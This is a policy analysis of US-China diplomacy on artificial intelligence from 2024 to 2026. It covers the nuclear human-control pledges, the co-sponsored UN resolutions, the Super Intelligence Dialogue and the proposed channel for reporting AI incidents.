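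The presidents did agree to a written text that day, together with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and none mentions AI. The point on nuclear war would have been an obvious place to include it, since there the three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Russia's presence may explain the omission, because Russia had no part in the Lima statement or in any bilateral understanding between Trump and Xi.

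Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents said, but he also had an interest in making it sound substantial. He listed the understanding among the major achievements of a trip that Reuters said "produced few tangible victories". Neither his department nor the trade talks he leads has authority over how soldiers use AI. Trump and Xi probably spoke about the subject and agreed in general terms, but it is much less certain that they settled on the formula Bessent gave. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

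### What "major" might mean

If "major" refers to size, the promise would cover a large missile attack but not a strike by a few drones. That would leave out some of the most dangerous cases, because even a small operation, such as a few autonomous drones sinking a patrol boat near Taiwan, could start a war.

The two governments could instead define "major" by the type of weapon. If that meant nuclear weapons alone, the promise would be close to what was agreed in Lima. Or they could define it by consequences, to cover any action likely to kill many people or provoke retaliation. That comes closest to the purpose, but someone would have to predict the consequences beforehand, and operations escalate by accident when nobody has predicted them. A cyberattack on a power grid would test all of these definitions, because it might involve only a few lines of code and no weapon in the ordinary sense,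 yet still put hospitals out of action across a region.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. An officer who presses a button to start a plan that software wrote is involved in it. Because Bessent spoke of how an operation is "launched", his wording would also allow a human to start a campaign in which autonomous weapons then chose their own targets for days.

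### Whether the pledges change anything

Nobody outside the two governments can check either pledge. Other countries can count missile silos by satellite, but the software in a command center is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector allowed to read the code could not tell whether the officer using it weighs its advice or just accepts it, and the government could install a different version afterward. Other countries might learn of a violation only after the weapons had been used.

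The pledges may also have required no change in either government's policy. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the Lima declaration was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. They say the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway. This is consistent with the word "maintain" and with leaders' interest in keeping the decision to start a nuclear war for themselves. It is less consistent with Sullivan's recollection that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. China may have withheld its consent because of other disputes, or some of the wording may have mattered more than the final sentence suggests.

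Keeping to the Lima statement requires no sacrifice today, but the statement could later rule out something military planners want. A government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders has a reason to automate its retaliation. Soviet leaders had that fear and built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to retaliate if they were dead, though by most accounts a few duty officers remained in the chain. Hypersonic missiles, or AI that made hidden launchers easier to find, could give Washington or Beijing the same reason to automate.

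Defenders of such statements reply that a leader's public statement sets a norm even when nobody can enforce it. They argue that an officer or engineer who objects to an automated system can cite the president, that other nuclear powers find it harder to refuse the same promise, and that diplomats have agreed wording to start from in the next negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Lima statement could be a model for the results of the new government dialogue, because each side can announce a sensible restraint for its own reasons without bargaining over it. This approach is attractive for two governments that distrust each other, but it works only for restraints that both already want.

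The sentence on nuclear war that the three leaders repeated in Shenzhen has been tested longer than any other statement of this kind. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in Geneva in 1985, and two years later they welcomed an agreement to set up centers for reducing nuclear risk in both capitals. The leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Russia invaded Ukraine fifty-two days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. The sentence was useful in the 1980s to governments that wanted further agreements, but it did little to restrain Russia in 2022. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, welcomed its return in Shenzhen but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

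The further work on AI had hardly begun. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, and warned that leaders' support does not last unless agencies on both sides have the staff and authority to sustain it. The nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen could in principle cover how each country uses AI in its warning systems, but Croucher notes that it has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

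## What did backing each other's UN resolutions in 2024 amount to?

While their officials were working on the Geneva talks and then the Lima statement, China and the United States also co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March 2024 and the Chinese one on 1 July. Neither resolution is binding, but each country endorsed wording that the other could accuse it of ignoring. Neither government appears to have co-sponsored an AI resolution from the other since, and the United States has become the most prominent opponent of UN work on governing AI.

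### What the two texts ask for

The American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), encourages countries to write their own rules for AI and to test systems before anyone uses them. The shorter Chinese resolution, the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. The co-sponsor counts below come from the Associated Press report *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, published by ABC News.

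| | US-led resolution (78/265) | China-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Purpose | Promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI and use it for the UN's development goals | Help developing countries build and use AI |
| Main requests | National rules, testing before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report incidents, labels on AI-generated content | Training, funding, joint laboratories, sharing of knowledge and technology |
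| Human rights | Calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General references to respecting human rights |
| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes" to a global consensus on AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Military AI | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Follow-up | No new report or body | A report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties of developing countries |

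The two resolutions overlap a good deal. Both promise to close the gap between rich and poor countries, and both favor transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. The Chinese resolution reaffirms the American one by name and repeats much of its definition of trustworthy AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called them complementary and said the American text was more general.

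Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, so they leave out the weapons and warning systems through which the two countries could do each other the most harm. Fu told reporters in July that the military side was also very important, but the two countries later voted differently on it. The resolutions also leave out the dangers that the Americans wanted to discuss in Geneva. The American delegate spoke of "existential challenges" when she introduced her draft at the March meeting, according to the United Nations' official summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. But the draft lists risks such as discrimination, invasion of privacy, accidents and malicious use. Neither resolution mentions chips, export controls or AI systems escaping human control.

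### Wording that served each side

The phrase most often linked to China is its call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Ten days before the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, the US Treasury proposed a rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. On the day of the adoption, Fu used the phrase to criticize the rule, saying it did not foster an inclusive business environment.

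However, the same phrase appears almost word for word in the American draft of 11 March, before China had signed it. In that draft, it is deep in a long paragraph about companies, which only recognizes a need for more collaboration to create such an environment. The Chinese resolution gives it a separate paragraph and "calls upon the international community" to provide it. The published documents do not show who proposed the phrase. Chinese diplomats may have put it into the American draft during the negotiations, or they may have found it there and seen that it was useful. Either way, the United States had already sponsored the wording, so its diplomats could hardly object to it in July.

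The Chinese resolution also expresses concern that "actions inconsistent with international law and the Charter" could hold back AI. This is probably aimed at American sanctions and export controls, which China regards as unlawful. The United States could sign because it thinks these measures are lawful.

China made a similar concession in March by backing the American resolution, which calls on states to refrain from using AI systems "that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The resolution leaves open who decides whether a system complies, so China could support it without admitting anything about its surveillance. Less than eight weeks later, American officials in Geneva complained about China's misuse of AI.

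China got less than it wanted. Fu said his government had hoped to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the resolution supports a central role only in "international development cooperation". It says the UN has "an important role to play" in building AI capacity. As in Geneva, Washington did not have to endorse the UN as the place to write the rules for AI. China probably accepted the narrower wording to win wide support, though it is not clear that the United States was the country that insisted on it.

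### What a co-sponsor commits itself to

A country co-sponsors a resolution by adding its name to the draft before the Assembly acts on it. It publicly endorses the whole text and shares the credit, but it takes on no legal duty and does not have to spend money, change a law or report on what it has done. These two resolutions are also full of soft verbs like "encourages" and qualifications like "where appropriate".

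Co-sponsoring a resolution still shows slightly more support than letting it pass. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so a country that disliked one could have stayed silent. About seventy of the 193 members let the American resolution pass in March without sponsoring it, and China could have done the same. But when well over half the members sponsor a resolution, one country's sponsorship reveals little about its policy. The two countries' support for each other's resolutions attracted attention because they were rivals.

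### How they arranged it, and what each gained

Little about the negotiations is public. The American delegate said her country had worked with more than 120 others on its text. The draft of 11 March lists fifty-five sponsors, including Brazil, Singapore and South Africa but not China, so China must have joined in the last ten days before adoption. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) mentions four rounds of consultations with member states on the Chinese draft. Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in "this whole process", which suggests that American diplomats helped with the wording and didn't just sign at the end.

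No published account describes a deal in which China sponsored the American resolution in March in return for American sponsorship of the Chinese one in July. The timing would fit such a deal, as would the Chinese resolution's respectful mention of the American one. But the two governments may not have needed a deal. Most of the world sponsored each text without being offered anything comparable, and neither country wanted to look opposed to safe AI or to helping poor countries.

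The United States gained the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, written largely in American terms that the Chinese resolution then repeated. China gained a claim to speak for developing countries. Xinhua presented the adoption of China's resolution as proof of the country's "pivotal role" and wrote of over 140 countries "saying yes", but that was the number of sponsors. The whole Assembly had agreed to the resolution without a vote. China and Zambia then hosted a high-level meeting to follow it up, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

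China also gained an argument against American controls. At a Security Council briefing that December, Fu said that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers" (Zhang 2024, *China's envoy*). The argument had no visible effect on American policy, which had grown more restrictive during 2024.

### The American turn against UN governance

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies to continue this work. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who report every year on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states, companies and researchers. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma (2025), called the resolution that created them "a significant step forward" in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. The United States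 had opposed the initiative in the Security Council the day before the dialogue's launch in September, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The disagreement came to a vote in February 2026, when the Secretary-General submitted the names of the forty experts. The United States asked for a recorded vote and objected strongly to the panel's existence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, and its allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, the Inquirer reported. The American delegation must have known it would lose, and presumably wanted its objection on the record. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted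 that anyone had called a vote, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

About a week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) also quoted him as saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

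Even so, a White House adviser gave a speech about adoption and economic growth at the Global Dialogue's first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They also report that governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups ranked safety first. This demand from governments helps to explain why China chose capacity-building for its 2024 resolution.

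### Separate coalitions

China has meanwhile started its own organization. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. China had proposed it a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join until the day of the signing. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres posed with the signatories.

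Speakers at a private discussion among experts and officials, which Tanner and colleagues summarized, called the organization more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. The criticism about African members seems too harsh, given that ten of the twenty-nine founders are African. But twenty-nine is far fewer than the 140 or more countries that sponsored China's resolution. Joining an organization commits a government to more than adding its name to a recommendation does, so the drop gives some idea of how little sponsors committed to in 2024. Some members also haven't chosen China's side, since Brazil and Serbia had both been among the first sponsors of the American resolution.

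The United States has been recruiting too. Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and rare-earth supplies, reached twenty-four signatories in June 2026, and thirty-four countries joined the United States in a statement favoring a pro-growth approach to AI. Some participants in the same discussion worried that the two groupings would together make AI look like a contest between two blocs.

### The Security Council in September 2026

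On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of the most capable AI systems. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reported that the United States and China took opposite positions. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026) reported that he also said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance.

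China's position sounds more cooperative, but its allies attached conditions. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls on AI, according to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Pakistan, a founding member of the new organization in Shanghai, said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. This complaint, which Fu had also drawn from the 2024 resolution, shows how a global agreement on AI safety could turn into a dispute about access to chips.

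The United States refused to let the UN run AI incident reporting, but it was willing to discuss the subject with China. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In the same week, the United States proposed to China a line for reporting serious incidents. China took part in both the UN discussions and the talks with the United States.

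The closest the United States and China have come to repeating their 2024 support for each other's resolutions may be a Security Council statement on AI. Such a statement normally needs the agreement of every Council member, including both countries. But the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the statement avoids taking direct positions on AI governance, and accepting a shared text is a weaker gesture than sponsoring a rival's proposal.

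The exchange of support in 2024 depended on the American government wanting a UN resolution on AI and on both texts requiring almost nothing. Another text that required so little would be easy to write. The last session of the Global Dialogue that the General Assembly has authorized so far is in New York in May 2027, and extending the Dialogue would take a new resolution. Nothing American officials said in 2026 suggests they would sponsor one.

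## How did government talks resume in 2026, and what did they agree?

In 2026, American officials rejected UN governance of AI while reopening talks on AI with China. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to the talks. Senior trade negotiators held a first session in New York in September. A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced the SI Dialogue and an incident channel, and promised to hold another exchange in November. The presidents met in Shenzhen that month, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate round of the dialogue.

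### Why there were no talks in 2025

The new American administration saw AI chiefly as a race the United States had to win, so it had little interest in repeating the Geneva talks, where the Americans had mostly heard complaints about export controls. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called the competition "fierce" on Fox News and warned against complacency, according to Mitchell (2026) in the Daily Signal.

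The trade war also hindered AI talks. In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent, and their senior economic officials spent much of the year negotiating a truce. If China pressed for AI talks in those months, it did so quietly. Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation when he met Trump in Busan, South Korea, that October, but no AI talks followed.

### The alarm over Mythos

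On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company held it back from general release and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their own systems first. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic refused. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese government was behind the request. The refusal was a problem for Beijing because Chinese banks and power companies use some of the same software as everyone else and could not use the model to check it. Washington's problem was that other developers would probably build comparable models before long and might be less careful with them.

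Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had led the two governments to quietly discuss an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). On the Sunday before the summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had in other areas. Sullivan, who had failed to interest Trump's team in the subject during the transition, said the team's attitude had changed within a few weeks. Mitchell reported that by 7 May the two governments were considering recurring talks.

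The timing and the officials' own explanation are convincing evidence that Mythos triggered the talks on the American side. The evidence is weaker for Beijing, which did not mention Mythos or any other model when it announced the talks in May. Mythos is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Trump's visit was planned before Anthropic announced the model. Leaders want their meetings to produce results, and an agreement to hold talks is about the easiest result to reach. Mythos probably put AI on the agenda, and the summit gave officials a deadline for reaching an agreement.

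Some Chinese commentators argued in July that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with developing countries at a conference in Shanghai that month, according to Asia Times (2026). But the presidents had reached their agreement two months earlier, so the partnerships cannot explain it and at most gave the Americans another reason to follow through.

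### Beijing, 14–15 May

Before the summit, Chinese officials said they had no specific information to release about AI. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took even this reply as a hint that diplomats were working on the subject. They traced the effort back to the Woodside agreement and the Geneva talks, treating it as the revival of an old channel.

China announced the result on 19 May, four days after the summit ended. Answering a question at a press briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, Xinhua reported. The published summary gave no date, agenda or list of agencies for the dialogue. The White House issued no announcement of its own, though Trump and Bessent "kind of confirmed it informally", according to Geopolitechs.

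The Americans may have kept quiet because an administration that promised to win the AI race had little to gain from publicizing talks with its main competitor. China had more reason to publicize them, since the announcement let Guo describe the two countries as equals in AI. Neither government has explained the difference, and the American silence could also have been due to disorganization.

Much of the attention in Beijing was on chips. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was not on the White House's first list of business leaders for the trip. When he boarded the president's plane during a refueling stop in Alaska, observers immediately began looking for meaning in it, according to Fudan University. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a group of specialists on technology relations were unsure how promising the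 newly announced channels were.

Two months later, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, and four of its sources said Bessent would lead for the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected little from a first meeting. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, he suggested that the two sides might agree on definitions of some basic terms, such as "frontier model". But the texts the governments published in September define no terms.

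### New York, 20 September

Four days before the New York meeting, Axios published an interview in which Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States. The session was part of the eighth round of trade talks, and tariffs took up much of it.

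American and Chinese officials both confirmed that they had discussed AI. Bessent called the day a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" and said they had discussed setting up a formal dialogue (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges over the whole trade round as candid, in-depth and constructive. The only publicly known concrete proposal comes from Bessent, who said the United States had suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

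On 24 September the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, He Yadong, said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to China Central Television, the state broadcaster. That wording is narrower than the English headlines. The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, but this was certainly their first session on it under that mechanism. The phrase also let both governments start again without saying what had happened to the channel opened under Biden.

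The spokesman added that China would stay in close touch with the United States on follow-up work under the same mechanism. Four months had passed since the Beijing summit, compared with six between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks. This time, a further agreement came within the week.

### Washington, 23–25 September

The White House published the American text late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the state visit. Xinhua published China's text the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on the Chinese list of eight.

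The mandate in both texts is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology, which the two governments could do without agreeing on anything. The wording is useful to both governments because "risks" covers what the Americans wanted to discuss in Geneva, while "benefits" leaves China room to bring up joint research or access to technology, both of which it raised there without success.

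The table compares what each government had said about the dialogue by early December.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Same |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |
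| Sharing methods for testing models | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in the published list |
| Place in government | Not stated in the fact sheet | Follow-up under the trade mechanism, according to the Commerce Ministry |
| Permanent leader | Not named | Not named |

Only the American side claimed an agreement to use the term "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported it from the American fact sheet, but the Chinese list does not include it, and Chinese officials were still using "AI" in November. Xi may have agreed, out of politeness, to let Trump use his own term. The difference could matter if the dialogue ever tries to define its scope, because "super intelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, while the administration uses it for all AI.

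The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese list does not connect that memorandum to the AI Dialogue, so the AI and military talks appear to be proceeding separately. The incident channel was the more concrete of the two AI commitments, but nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

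### What the presidents said in public

Trump argued against new controls on AI during the week of the summit. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that the Justice Department could prosecute people who misused the technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* noted in November that he had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

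Meanwhile, Trump's Treasury secretary was negotiating a channel with China. Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. They do differ, but less than it seems, because neither the dialogue nor the channel requires an American company to test a model, delay a release or change how it works. Trump could therefore approve both and still believe he had left AI as it was. The conflict would be harder to avoid if the talks led to a shared standard that companies had to meet.

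Trump's claim about China's position is more doubtful. A few hours after his post, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". China also regulates its AI companies more closely than the United States regulates its own. Trump may have meant only that Xi wouldn't accept foreign limits on Chinese AI, which is probably true.

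Xi's phrase is easy to support because it rules out no particular model or use. Roytburg noted that it closely matched what speakers at the UN Security Council had said the day before. The phrase also suited his visit. One of his main aims was to get looser American chip controls, and a leader who sounds responsible about AI can more easily argue that his country should be allowed to buy the hardware for it. The concern about control may still be sincere, since a government that insists on supervising its own society has good reason to dislike machines it cannot supervise. China did not make the dialogue conditional on chips in either of the texts published after the Washington summit.

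### Why Treasury and trade officials lead

No official has publicly explained in detail why the Treasury leads for the United States, but a likely reason is that Bessent and He already had a working channel. They had negotiated the trade truce, they met before summits, and each could take a question directly to his president. The Geneva channel was defunct, and adding AI to an existing negotiation was easier than setting up a new one. Bessent also had personal influence, and by September he was the official who spoke most often about AI talks with China.

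The arrangement solves one problem from the 2024 Geneva talks, the mismatch between the delegations, which MacCarthy and Schonander warned could happen again. In New York the delegation leaders were counterparts, and Vice Premier He outranked anyone China had sent to Geneva. But both are trade negotiators. Neither runs a body that tests AI models, and no published delegation list shows whether anyone who does was in the room.

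Expertise can be added later, and a senior negotiator may be the right person to get agencies at home to cooperate. The dependence on trade is harder to fix. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also be the ones fighting over tariffs. Holding the talks in this setting also makes it tempting to link AI to other issues. China could offer cooperation on AI incidents in return for chips, or withhold it in protest at a new restriction. In 2024 the Americans tried to prevent such bargaining by keeping export controls off the agenda, but that is much harder in a meeting about trade.

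Bessent cannot make such bargains by himself, since the Commerce Department administers the controls. AsiaOne reported that he had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but that after Shenzhen he played down their differences and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. China's negotiators have some reason to wonder which department will decide, and for now they may conclude that only Trump can.

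It is unclear whether the dialogue still belongs to the trade talks. The Commerce Ministry placed it there on 24 September, but trade and AI have separate entries in the Chinese list published two days later. The separate entries could mark the start of an independent body with its own staff, or just reflect how officials arranged the list.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's aims at a dinner in New York held by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs the unofficial digital economy dialogue. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the government dialogue, which should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also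 said new areas of risk management would be needed as the technology advanced.

Testing is a sensible subject because both countries already do it, though differently. American developers work with CAISI voluntarily, while Chinese companies have legal duties that include safety evaluation. A tester might give a model a series of tasks that resemble steps in a cyberattack, first with its safeguards on and then with them off, and count how many it completes. The two governments could compare how they design such tasks, how many attempts they allow and how they get a model to show its full ability. They would not have to share the model, and they might not have to share the tasks, which could be dangerous if misused. But even a general description of a test can reveal what a government fears and what its models can do, so officials would have to decide how much to tell a rival.

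So far, only the American side has made this promise. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) presented the exchange of testing methods as part of the Shenzhen dialogue, but the Chinese texts from September and November do not mention testing. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), by the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), he called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture but did not reply to Bessent's proposal.

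AI was also a small part of the evening. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, led with trade, as did Sedensky's Associated Press report, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). Four days earlier, Bessent and Greer had held a video call with He Lifeng to prepare for the summit. China's readout, published by Xinhua, recorded "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions and did not mention AI.

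### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where both were attending a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to China's readout, from Xinhua, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, but the readout recorded no new decision on AI and no session of the dialogue. The White House does not appear to have published a readout.

The American account comes mainly from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions and insisted that competition would not affect this understanding. He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions again three days before the presidents met, so the talks had evidently not softened American policy on China's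 main request.

Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the regional summit that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but he also told reporters that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. His tone had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was, but he did not name a guardrail. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish guardrails. That probably overstates what happened, because the Chinese readout records no such agreement and Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions safeguards only as part of the understanding on military use.

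### Did the November round take place?

There is no public record of a separate round. As of 17 November, the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a session since then, named any attendees or published a result. It is therefore unclear whether anyone with experience of testing models has taken part in the dialogue.

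The two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Their September texts did not specify who would take part, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If the summit counts, they met the deadline. But the two presidents met for an hour and also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, which left little time for methods of testing models. Officials may also have met quietly on the sidelines of the summit, or the round may have been delayed.

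The last of these seems slightly more likely than a secret meeting, because China was quick to publicize progress on trade. Ng reported that on the day of the summit, China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which had been agreed at the same series of summits. The ministry said the board had met by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. A first session of the AI Dialogue would have been just as easy to announce as a success. But governments sometimes keep technical talks private, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no session took place.

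Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters identified the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as business for that meeting. Neither government has publicly announced an AI session or named officials to hold one. In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The plan could include dates and staff for the AI Dialogue, but China's readout did not describe its contents.

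## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

The United States and China have agreed to create a line for alerting each other to AI incidents, but have published almost nothing about how it would work. Neither government has said which incidents count, who must report them, how quickly, or in how much detail, and there is no public sign that the line is running. Older hotlines, including several between Washington and Beijing, show what the line would need and how it could fail, since calls on some of them went unanswered.

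### What the two governments have settled

Each of the September 2026 texts has one sentence on the subject, saying the countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Bessent had proposed "a notification mechanism", according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). That suggests a duty to report, whereas a communication channel may leave reporting voluntary. The day after the proposal, China had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The drafters may have chosen the looser wording to get China's agreement, or they may have seen no difference between the two terms.

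Bessent said in November that the line was for serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that it would cover incidents involving each country's models. That would make the country where a model was built responsible for reporting, but neither government's text says so. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, wanted a broader channel. She told Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Joint monitoring would require far more regular contact between technical staff than an emergency line does.

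On 12 November, EconoTimes still described the channel as under development. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen summit nor Bessent's account, as reported by AsiaOne, mentions the channel. Neither government appears to have named an office to run it or announced a test, though they could have opened it quietly.

If the two governments don't agree which incidents belong to this line and which to the military crisis memorandum that Xinhua listed in September, an autonomous drone that strayed into Chinese airspace could fall under both or neither.

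### What earlier lines did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington and be translated. The two governments signed an agreement the following June to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teleprinter line, despite the popular image of a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate accurately and think before replying. Operators sent test messages every hour to check the line.

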